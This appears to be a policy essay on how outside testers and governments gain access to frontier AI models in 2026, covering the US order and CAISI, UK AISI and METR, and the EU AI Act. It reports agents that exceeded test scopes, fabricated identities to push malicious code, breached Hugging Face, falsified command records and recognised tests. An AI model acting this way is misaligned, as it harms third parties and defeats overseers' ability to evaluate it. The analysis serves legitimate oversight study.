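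Clause 3(a) requires a classified set of standard tests to measure a model's "advanced cyber capabilities", and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify after consulting the National Cyber Director (a White House official), the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The tests cover only cyber capabilities, so being able to help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify a model.

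Clause 3(b) sets up a voluntary framework under which a developer may ask the government whether a model in development is covered. The developer may also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its planned release to other "trusted partners", and may help the government choose those partners. The partners would use their early access to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

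The 30 days are a maximum, so a company could offer a week and still take part. An earlier draft reportedly set a 90-day window, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The government's access is also subject to confidentiality, nondisclosure, security and intellectual-property requirements that protect the company's secrets. No clause requires the government to publish anything about a model it has reviewed.

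Clause 3(c) prevents officials from reading the section as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits, but it does not limit Congress or the government's other powers. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration had separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. A company invited to volunteer by the same administration may reasonably wonder what would happen if it declined.

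The order's general provisions also weaken it as a basis for oversight. Agencies must carry it out with whatever money they have, and nobody can enforce it in court. A later president can revoke it, as Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if officials define covered models too narrowly, or if the review is too short to find the risks.

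### The instruction to stop publishing

A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while they implemented the order. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who had pushed for security considerations to play a bigger role in testing. CAISI could still evaluate models internally. The Journal relied on unnamed sources, and the White House spokeswoman's published reply praised Cairncross without mentioning the halt.

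The newspaper's sources disagreed about the reason for the instruction. The stated concern was national security, but some officials thought that Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over testing and that the order had given a new group work CAISI was already doing. Either a rivalry between offices or a real fear of disclosure could have led to the instruction.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected within three weeks in a letter of 26 June to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser (Budd, 2026). He argued that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had warned American businesses about security flaws in its models. He accepted the administration's security aims, praised the NSA's expertise and proposed that the NSA and CAISI work together. He asked only that officials allow CAISI to publish "to the extent possible", which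 left the decision with the officials who had stopped publication.

The halt means the public no longer gets a government assessment of the American models that most Americans use, but the centre still publishes other work. On 23 July it and its British counterpart published their UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities (2026), which covered a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The centre also still issues guidance, including a document on NIST's website about preparing for incidents during training and testing. Three weeks after the Kimi K3 assessment, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, wrote to Lutnick to ask about a narrower gap. According to House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026), the centre had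 stopped publishing information on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models.

In the intelligence cases, the agencies under scrutiny had a reason to keep findings secret and often the power to do so. Here the testers' own government stopped publication, not the companies being tested. At the time, OpenAI was publicly asking for CAISI to have more resources and responsibilities.

A legal right of access would not have prevented this. If Congress had required every developer to hand over its models, with heavy fines for refusal, CAISI could have tested more of them, but the White House could still have withheld the reports. The model in the first section assumes the tester can choose whether to publish, weighing this against the risk of losing access, but CAISI's staff no longer had that choice. A statutory duty to publish would have been more useful, because officials would have had to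 break the law to give the instruction. The overdue surveillance court ruling suggests that they might have done so anyway unless someone could take them to court.

### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by the deadline at the start of August but did not release it. Outside observers had expected to read it because the order had classified the benchmarking process but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that the administration would not share a document with everyone merely because it was unclassified (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft.

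On 4 August officials presented the framework to leading AI companies at the White House, and the companies agreed to it. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from people who were briefed. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that the framework covers closed models, whose developers keep the trained model private, that are state-of-the-art and pose national security risks. Her source told her that officials had not clearly defined either condition.

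Officials reportedly asked for models as close to launch as possible. Testers of a near-final model see roughly what customers will get, but they have at most 30 days to find faults in a product the company is ready to sell, when a serious repair would be expensive. During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment that logs access in detail. Axios reported that employees would have limited access to it, which Nolan takes to mean the company's own staff. If she is right, the limit matters because companies often use their newest models internally long before anyone outside can test them.

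Open-weight models appear to fall outside the framework, including the Chinese releases that worry Washington most. The government can still download and test those Chinese models without permission. Smaller and open-source developers say they fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval.

Three large companies helped to shape rules that their smaller rivals could not read, and the resulting complaint fits Stigler's account of capture. But governments routinely consult firms they want to join a voluntary scheme. To show capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense, a critic would have to compare the drafts with the final text and trace changes to the companies' comments. Outsiders cannot do this while the text is secret, and the companies cannot easily clear themselves. Critics who want less regulation also dislike the secrecy. Adam Thierer of R Street, a think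 tank that favours free markets, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime".

Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and sued for them. In September the government released 132 pages with nearly everything blacked out. The group passed them to the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in them beyond the names of two officials who had taken part in the discussions, one of them Kratsios. Protect Democracy's lawyer said the group would continue the lawsuit and expected to agree soon on a schedule for further releases.

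### The centre by November 2026

CAISI had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House asked its new head, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign after only days in the job. Some officials attributed this to the administration's feud with the company. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that his successor, Chris Fall, left in July after three months and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. In the autumn the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

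On 8 November the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that the centre still had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. The Kimi K3 report and the new guidance qualify that description. The centre's budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former government officials, who asked not to be named to protect current staff, said that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to an office of the White House. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

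An informal reporting line is difficult to oversee because no document has to record it. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings out of deference to the technology industry. Others argued that a closer connection could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, and both could happen at once. White House staff rewrote the privacy board's report to Congress in the board's first years, which is a reason to take the critics seriously, though nobody has yet shown that a CAISSI finding was altered.

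The overseers at the top have also changed. Trump chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead his new Super Intelligence Force while Clayton's office was still withholding the surveillance court's overdue ruling. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre's role as serving as "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. government". This may be a further problem, because the centre has to keep companies on good terms with the government, and a critical report about one of them makes that harder.

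### The case for secrecy

There are good reasons to keep some test results secret. Criminals could follow a detailed account of how a model broke into a network, and a ranking of models by hacking skill would help them choose one. If a threshold were public, a developer might train a model to score just below it. Budd wanted publication but warned that foreign adversaries could steal American technology or tamper with the data used to train models.

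Published tests also lose their value. The questions can end up in the training data for companies' next models, which may then do well because they have in effect been trained on the answers. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, which builds tests for AI models, makes this argument in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Scale worked with the centre on a 600-question chemistry benchmark, which Scale published in October 2026, and Fenkell said the data had to be held back so that it would be new to the models.

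Companies' willingness to share is the strongest practical consideration in a voluntary scheme. A developer that lends the government a version of its model without safeguards takes a risk, since a leak could help attackers and an unflattering report could drive away customers. If publication made companies withdraw, the government would lose its early access to new models in exchange for a few public reports. The risk of leaks also grows with the scheme, and the Congressional Research Service points out that a government store of sensitive model details would be a target for attackers.

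These arguments support withholding the test questions, the attack methods and the results for unreleased models, but give much less support to withholding a score once the model is on sale. The Kimi K3 report, which UK AISI and CAISI published after the halt, gave scores without including a working attack. It put Kimi K3's success rate at 32 per cent on a public test of attacks on the software behind Google's Chrome browser, against 24 per cent for the best earlier open-weight model. Kimi K3 never managed the most serious kind of attack in 41 tasks, while the most capable models did so in 20 on average. The report also warned that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, after it completed one simulated attack in ten attempts.

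The two centres therefore publicly reported a dangerous capability in a model that anyone would soon be able to download. A similar page about a closed American model, whose developer can block misuse, seems unlikely to do more harm. The government might answer that an American company might stop cooperating, whereas Moonshot AI had no agreement to withdraw from. A legal right of access would remove much of that argument, because testing would depend less on the companies' consent. The argument would be weaker still if a company had already published its own test results, as many do.

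### Research centres as independent assessors

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026) proposes bringing in outside judgement without ending the secrecy. It objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides whether a model meets it. If the benchmark is badly designed, no outside expert can catch the mistake.

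The author, Mingyan (Iris) Liu, wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research and development centres to assess developers' models. Private bodies, often universities or non-profits, run these centres with government money to do long-term technical work. Her candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, and centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. They already have secure facilities, technical staff and contracts with the department. Their sponsorship agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers. Liu concedes that another layer of assessment would add time and cost, but thinks both manageable. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when the government approves cloud services for its own use.

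Liu's second recommendation is that NIST consult the NSA and CISA and then publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. A company that receives a powerful model weeks before its competitors gains a commercial advantage, and outsiders cannot currently check why the government and the developer chose that company.

The research centres would help make up for CAISI's shortage of expertise. CAISI has $10 million a year and would struggle to hire enough specialists in computer security, chemistry and biology while AI companies compete for the same people. The centres would also have little reason to fear displeasing a developer, but their independence from the government is more doubtful. The Defense Department sponsors several of them and also contains the NSA, whose judgements they would review. An assessor who concluded that the NSA had set the threshold too high would be criticising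 part of its own sponsor and could lose future contracts.

The proposal would also do little about a halt like the one in June. It would make the criteria for partners public, but the assessors' findings on models would go to agencies that need not release them. Congress could combine the two ideas by requiring each assessor to write, along with its secret report, a short public statement of which model it tested, for how long, and whether it agreed with the NSA's decision. The statement would reveal no attack methods. If officials blocked it, the assessor could at least tell the congressional intelligence committees that it existed.

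## Outside testers admitted by consent: Britain's AI Security Institute and METR

CAISI has a small budget and, since June 2026, little freedom to publish what it finds. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a better-funded government body, tests models from many of the same companies, as does METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in California. UK AISI and METR both have strong technical staff but no legal right to see a model, so they are a good test of how much expertise can do for an overseer that still needs the companies' permission.

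### What a tester needs to see

Much of the debate about access starts from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), by the computer scientist Stephen Casper and colleagues. The paper distinguishes four levels of access. With black-box access, a tester can only send a model inputs and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information. White-box access covers the full system, so the tester can study its inner workings, fine-tune it (train it further) and design stronger attacks. Outside-the-box access covers material beyond the model itself, such as records of how the company trained it. The voluntary outside audits publicly known in 2024 had mostly used black-box access, which the paper calls very limiting.

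In practice a tester negotiates for particular things, and may get some of the deeper ones without the others.

| What the tester gets | What it can help to find |
|---|---|
| The version that customers use | How the model responds to ordinary requests and simple attacks |
| A version without safeguards | What the model could do for someone who got round its filters |
| Reasoning traces, the text a model generates while working towards an answer | Why the model took an action, and whether its reasoning mentions a test |
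| Internal logs | How the model behaved in the company's own work |
| Weights, the numbers that a model learns in training | Abilities that appear only after retraining or close study |
| Training records | Where a behaviour may have come from |

Test results also depend on time and computing power. An agent is a model that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser. In 2026 UK AISI reported that raising the usual limits on an agent's computing power changed its measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks it could solve and the apparent pace of progress. A tester with a week and a small computing allowance may therefore underrate a model without making any mistake.

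Deep access has drawbacks. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, but also values it because testers can easily repeat their queries, the same method works on any kind of model, and there is less risk than with stronger access. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) warns that an audit of a highly capable model may itself reveal ways to misuse it, and recommends security clearances for people who do deeper audits. Clearances would protect the secrets, but they would also give the government a say in who the testers are, as it has with the surveillance court's advisers.

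More recent work calls for access to the company as well as the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes assessing developers' safety and security practices. METR tried something similar for its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models, read their reasoning traces and review unpublished evidence about how the companies control their agents. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) credits this access with allowing the group to state a limit on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed, and argues that checking a company periodically is more promising than checking each model at its public release. METR wrote that report for its supporters, so a favourable account is to be expected, but the argument for periodic checks is sound because companies use models internally before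 release.

### Models that recognise a test

Black-box test results are faithful to how a system would behave in practice only if the model behaves the same way in a test as it does elsewhere. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* says this faithfulness is guaranteed, a claim that has become harder to defend since the paper was published.

Some AI agents can now infer a great deal about the environment they run in. In April 2026, UK AISI ran an open-source agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, on its own research platform. Despite initial countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of the human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. Such an agent can presumably tell that it is being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for its current flagship model, has a section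 on "verbalized metagaming", in which a model reasons about how it will be graded or rewarded. Six days after launch, OpenAI added a warning that a lack of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable across settings.

A rough calculation shows how much this weakens a clean result. The numbers are invented. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has some dangerous tendency, and has a test that exposes the tendency nine times in ten. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to

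(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 1 per cent.

Now suppose that a dangerous model recognises the test 80 per cent of the time and behaves well whenever it does. The test then exposes the tendency only 0.2 × 0.9 = 18 per cent of the time, and after a pass the chance of danger is

(0.1 × 0.82) / (0.1 × 0.82 + 0.9) ≈ 8 per cent.

The tester has learned almost nothing, and running the same test again adds little if the model recognises it again for the same reason.

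Deep access lets a tester read the reasoning traces, set aside runs in which the model mentions a test, and give the remaining runs more weight. Internal logs show how the model behaved during real work, when it had less reason to suspect an examination. With the weights, a tester can also retrain the model to try to bring out what it does not show when asked. None of this is conclusive, since a model might recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning. But a tester with black-box access cannot even estimate the 80 per cent, and may report the result as if that figure were zero.

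### What Britain's institute has, and on what terms

UK AISI is part of the British government's science and technology department. No Act of Parliament gives it the power to demand a model, and it describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary collaborations. Its budget is around $80 million a year, going by the Associated Press's comparison with CAISI. In February 2024 it announced that it had recruited leaders from DeepMind and Oxford and taken on 23 researchers, and by May it had more than 30 technical researchers. Hiring from developers is probably the only way to build such a team fast, though the recruits may bring the developers' outlook with them.

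The developers give the institute considerable access. In 2024 it and its American counterpart jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release, and in 2025 it tested a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. As a trusted partner, it can switch off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block help with hacking. By July 2026 it was also attacking companies' internal monitors, which are meant to catch misbehaving agents, to find their weak points. The institute has published far more of what it learned than CAISI has.

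It is less clear who can object to a publication. In its account of a serious incident that summer, UK AISI says that it warned GitHub, the software platform involved, before going public, and that it is still working closely with Anthropic and OpenAI. It does not say whether either company could review or change the text. METR prints such terms at the top of its reports, and the British institute would be easier to trust if it did the same. Unlike METR, it is also a government body, so its ministers could tell it to stop publishing, as the White House told CAISI.

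### Unwelcome results in August and September 2026

UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, named two of the institute's most important partners, Anthropic and OpenAI. In late July, institute staff had run a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, an agent went beyond the task and acted against real people and organisations on the internet, 19 times in total. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent invented several online identities to pressure a volunteer to accept malicious code for a public software project. The volunteer refused, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

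Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 went wrong, compared with 1 of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference is large, but the runs were not independent, because most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort and later agents reused accounts it had left behind.

The report also embarrassed the institute. Its staff had left internet access open, had no system for monitoring the runs live, and had sometimes misconfigured the task so that it seemed impossible to solve by legitimate means. The actions began on 25 July, and the security team noticed them on the 28th only because of unusual traffic. The institute could not yet tell when the agent had realised it was acting in the real world, or how far it had believed the scenario was fictional. This is the recognition problem in reverse, because a model that mistakes the real world for a test may do things it would otherwise avoid.

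The incident report is weaker evidence than it looks that testers who depend on developers' consent can still speak out. The story might have come out anyway, because strangers had received the agent's messages and GitHub had to remove what the agent left behind. The institute also worded the report considerately towards the developers, stressing that it had removed their safeguards and that the public could not buy the models in that form.

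The result it published on 28 September is better evidence. UK AISI found that, in simulations, OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra attacked the software supply chain without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models had. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) gives the rate as 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, with OpenAI's classifiers switched off. The attacks were simulated, so no outside victim could have forced the institute to publish. The finding was also commercially awkward for OpenAI. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a blog post by the security company Socket, reports that OpenAI had launched Astra with the claim that it never went beyond its authorised target, whereas Sol had done so 48 per cent of the time. The launch announcement left out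 outside testers' less flattering findings, including simulated supply-chain attacks, though OpenAI did describe them in the system card.

The company disclosed the bad news, but in the longer document that fewer people read. A tester can correct that emphasis by publishing on its own website. UK AISI did so 25 days after the launch, which was useful to later customers but too late to affect the release decision.

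The institute's candour has not obviously harmed it. In October it published a further study of why Mythos 5 behaved as it did. It has also asked METR to review its handling of the July incident, and they were still settling the review's scope when the report came out.

### How METR works with the companies

METR accepts no payment for assessing risks, though the companies supply access and tokens, the units of text by which developers charge for model use. Its home page lists 22 assessments, 19 marked "Partnership" and three marked "No company involvement". Those three cover the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek and Qwen. CAISI's public record has a similar pattern, although METR has also published a great deal about American models.

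The terms of the partnerships have varied. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published report. METR noted that no other report on its website had required such approval. Lucas Sato, a METR staff member, later said the review had removed details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from reasoning traces and some background on an interim report. He said the cuts had not affected the conclusions or the tone, and thought the review was reasonable for a document that METR had not intended as formal oversight.

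Two months later, METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's experiments on whether a malicious person could retrain its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to be dangerous. METR again needed the company's approval to publish, under a nondisclosure agreement. It made 17 recommendations, but OpenAI had issued guidelines on which recommendations would count as in scope. For the 2026 Frontier Risk Report, METR saw more than in any earlier project. It wrote a private report for each of the four companies and could reveal their unpublished evidence only with their approval.

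### The inquiry into OpenAI's agents

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an online repository for AI models and datasets, during a test of their hacking skills. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not learn of the breach until a week later. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR responded by proposing that independent researchers investigate the most serious incidents of this kind, or at least review the investigations. On 29 July OpenAI agreed to admit two of METR's staff, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety group.

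Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that their agreement with OpenAI allowed them to answer seven questions. Six resembled questions in METR's proposal, and OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The agreement left out three other topics from the proposal: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security damage, and the quality of the company's own investigation and planned repairs.

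OpenAI also set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the evidence came from the last week. The investigators could not examine agents' use of unauthorised message boards in training since May, or the continued compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, although the company had disclosed both.

The original plan was for two days at OpenAI's offices, but the company invited the team back twice, in early and mid-August, for six days in total. On the first two visits the investigators worked from about 285 transcripts of agents' activity, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. They wrote in their drafts that this evidence had gaps, and for the third visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts found by a broader search. They ended up with roughly 1,300, all with the agents' full reasoning traces, along with 1.2 million entries from the agents' main message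 board. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

To check whether the transcripts were complete, the team took a random sample of 100 messages and looked for the action that had sent each one. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. An overseer without engineers would have had to trust the first selection, and might not have known that it was a selection.

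Even so, there was much that they could not check:

- They could not question the main model involved, which accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents. OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident and told them that its own researchers could not use it either.
- They could not search OpenAI's systems for themselves and had to request data.
- The agents had falsified some of the records. At least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, contained false results for commands. Those the team found were small, obvious experiments, but a better forgery would have been harder to spot.
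- Agents had gained administrative control of a relevant system by 19 July, a day before OpenAI copied the message board. The investigators thought it unlikely that any agent had materially altered the board but could not rule it out.

There was also too much text for the investigators to read in full themselves. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If the average was two million, the whole set contained about 2 billion words, which would take one person reading full-time at 250 words a minute about 65 years. The investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents, using about $400,000 of computing that OpenAI provided free. They mainly used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and sometimes missed deception. They saw no sign that it had lied to them but doubted that they would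 have noticed.

The Senate staff who studied the CIA worked on computers that the agency supplied. OpenAI supplied a model that did some of the researchers' work, including the first reading of the evidence. Even a team with all the cleared experts it wanted could depend on the overseen company for that reading. Using another company's model would reduce this dependence, if the terms of access allowed it.

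OpenAI could also remove any information from the text that was not already public, except a general description of the scope and terms. It limited verbatim quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, where the private version had more than a hundred, so the investigators paraphrased the rest. They also changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after OpenAI's feedback. According to a statement at the top, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it. The investigators did not see OpenAI's own report before both reports came out on 26 August, and checking it was outside their scope.

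The published findings were still bad for OpenAI. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. But in a footnote, the authors write that METR depends on good relations with companies, and that they knew a difficult experience might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. These considerations "impacted judgment calls" in drafting, editing and negotiating the redactions, though the authors stand by their substantive conclusions.

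This is the pressure in the first section's model, described by the people under it. Overseers rarely admit to it in print. Nothing suggests that these testers hid a finding, but readers cannot know which sentences they softened, or by how much.

Some readers thought the word "independent" was misplaced. On the web forum LessWrong, which also carried *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, one commenter argued that OpenAI could redact what it disliked, refuse access next time and still get credit for openness. The commenter wanted developers to give investigators the kind of access and editorial freedom that the National Transportation Safety Board has after an accident, by law if necessary. Another reader agreed that the inquiry was limited but thought it much better than having only the company's version. Both are right, but the more serious objection is to the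 inquiry's scope. The excluded questions included how well OpenAI had protected everyone else, which even fully candid answers to the seven permitted questions could not show.

### The promise to embed evaluators

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, whose first proposal was to embed outside evaluators in AI companies. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026).

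Permanent evaluators would avoid some of the problems Wijk and colleagues had. They could watch a model during training and internal use, when there are fewer signs that it is being tested, and would not have to reconstruct events from files someone else had selected. They might have noticed in May that agents were leaving each other messages.

No statute obliges either company to keep its promises, so each can end its arrangement or let it shrink. The value of the promises will depend on the contracts. An evaluator needs to know how much notice the company must give before ending access, whether the company can reject a particular person, and who decides what to publish. It would also help if the evaluator could publicly report a refusal of access, even when the details are secret, so that a company could not quietly go back on its promise.

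Embedding also increases the risk of cultural capture. An evaluator who eats lunch with the engineers for a year will understand them better but will probably find it harder to embarrass them. Rotating evaluators between companies would help a little, but they would leave just as they came to know the systems.

### Reputation or selection

The hopeful reading of this record is that a tester's reputation protects its independence. METR and UK AISI are useful to developers because outsiders believe them, so a tester that hid a serious fault would lose the credibility that made it worth inviting. The sceptical reading is that evaluators look candid and cooperative to the public because developers admit only those they find acceptable.

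The first section's model can include reputation. In that model, the tester valued publishing a critical report at 20 but expected to lose 27 in access by doing so, so it kept quiet. Suppose it would also lose 50 in reputation if people learned that it had hidden the fault, and that there is a 20 per cent chance of this. Silence now carries an expected loss of 0.2 × 50 = 10, which raises the benefit of publishing to 30. This exceeds 27, so the tester publishes. If a nondisclosure agreement halves the chance of discovery, the benefit is only 25 and the tester stays silent. Reputation therefore works best where outsiders have some chance of finding out what the tester knew, and confidentiality reduces that chance.

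The company also has a reputation to lose. Had OpenAI shut out UK AISI after the September finding, journalists would have noticed. If the prospect of press attention lowers the chance of expulsion from 30 to 20 per cent, the expected loss from publishing falls from 27 to 18, and the tester publishes even without a reputation of its own to protect. Deeks's point about the executive applies too, since developers want the credibility that these testers give them.

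The events of 2026 fit the hopeful reading better on some points than on others. Companies do not seem to drop a respected tester for one bad report. UK AISI published damaging results about two partners within two months and kept working on one of the models concerned. METR was assessing Claude Opus 5.5 as a partner in September, four months after its risk report documented dozens of incidents of agent misbehaviour across the major companies.

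Outsiders can see when a developer expels an evaluator much more easily than when it narrows the terms of access. OpenAI agreed to seven of METR's questions and did not have to refuse the larger ones in public. The public knows about those only because METR insisted on describing the scope of its evaluation. The sceptical reading is therefore stronger about which questions are asked than about whether the answers are honest. It is also difficult to test, because no company has to keep a list of the evaluators it turned away and the terms they asked for.

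## The European Union's power to demand access to models

UK AISI and METR see models because developers let them, but in the European Union the regulator can fine a developer that refuses access. This power comes from the AI Act, a 2024 law that covers all the member states. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, through its AI Office.

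The Act requires every developer of such a model (a "provider") to respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Most providers must also write technical documentation and inform companies that build on the model, but open-source models without systemic risk can be exempt from both duties. Providers of the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk", must also test them for weaknesses, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattack. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains that releasing a model under an open licence does not exempt its developer from these extra duties. The Act therefore covers the open-weight models that appear to fall outside the White House framework. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026.

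### From a request for documents to a fine

The Commission's powers form a sequence.

| Article | What the Commission may do | When |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and other information | To assess compliance, or when the Act's scientific panel needs the information for its work |
| 92 | Evaluate the model, itself or through experts it appoints | When the information it obtained is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risk |
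| 93 | Request corrective measures, including withdrawal or recall of the model | When necessary and appropriate |
| 101 | Impose a fine | After an intentional or negligent breach, including a refusal of information or access |

In the European Commission's online edition of the Act, Article 91 obliges the provider to supply what the Commission requests. Article 92 then lets the AI Office evaluate a model after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. The office can investigate systemic risk in response to a warning from the scientific panel, but it does not need one. The Commission may demand access through an application programming interface (API), which lets software send requests to the model, or by "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

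Under *Article 93*, the Commission can require a provider to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about it. The article also lets the Commission order compliance with the duties on documentation, copyright and legal representatives, but it does not mention the extra duties for models with systemic risk. The Commission can still fine a company for breaching those extra duties, or restrict sales of the model, but it will normally need an evaluation before it can order a specific safety fix.

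Article 101 caps fines at 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the cap for companies with turnover above €500 million, so one with €20 billion risks a fine of up to €600 million. A start-up with €100 million in turnover risks up to €15 million, or 15 per cent of its turnover, though the Commission must keep any fine proportionate.

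It is unclear whether Article 101 allows penalties that accumulate until a company complies. The article refers to "periodic penalty payments", which usually work this way, but the sentence that grants the power to penalize companies mentions only fines. By contrast, an American company that defies a Section 702 order risks a new penalty every day. A wealthy AI developer might prefer a single fine to showing officials its most valuable product. The Commission could respond by restricting the model's sale in the EU, which would probably hurt the developer more than a fine.

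### Who sets the terms of an evaluation

The Act says little about how an evaluation should work. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, supplies most of the detail. Each demand for access must specify the technical means, the components and the deadline. The demand may also set minimum speeds and capacity, which prevents a company from complying while making the model too slow to test properly.

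The Commission may ask for the source code, the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while testers interact with it. It may also ask for everything the company's own employees can use, which would presumably include any version without safeguards. The provider must not impose constraints that "materially impede" the evaluation.

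Another rule allows the Commission to make the company switch off logs of what the testers do, as far as this is necessary to protect the evaluation. A company that could read the testers' questions might train its next model on them, or prepare explanations for faults before anyone had raised them.

On paper these terms are far stronger than those METR accepted at OpenAI, where the company fixed the period and supplied the transcripts. They would not solve every problem METR had, because the implementing rules do not expressly oblige a provider to keep an old model running, and a company could still have deactivated the one its regulator wanted to question. The Act also applies to models that a company places on the EU market, which may leave out those it uses only internally. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, maintains, according to Arab48, that the rules cover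 a model's whole life cycle. Whether they cover internal models could matter a great deal, because several of the worst incidents of 2026 involved models that the public could not buy.

### What protects the provider

Most of the provider's procedural rights apply when the Commission is considering a fine. The Commission must first send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. The provider can see the documents that the findings mention, with others' business secrets removed. The outside lawyers and technical experts it hires can normally see almost the whole file unredacted, but may not pass the secrets on to the provider. Neither the provider nor its advisers have a right to see the Commission's internal documents. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, or up to ten if further investigation restarts that period. The EU's Court of Justice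 can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

A provider has fewer protections when the Commission asks for access. The Commission must state the legal basis, purpose and reasons for its demand, and the provider may ask for more time. The provider may also object to an expert the Commission has chosen, but the Commission may end the appointment on that ground only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not qualify. The provider therefore cannot veto its examiners. This rule is reasonable, since one reason to doubt voluntary testing is that developers can choose their testers.

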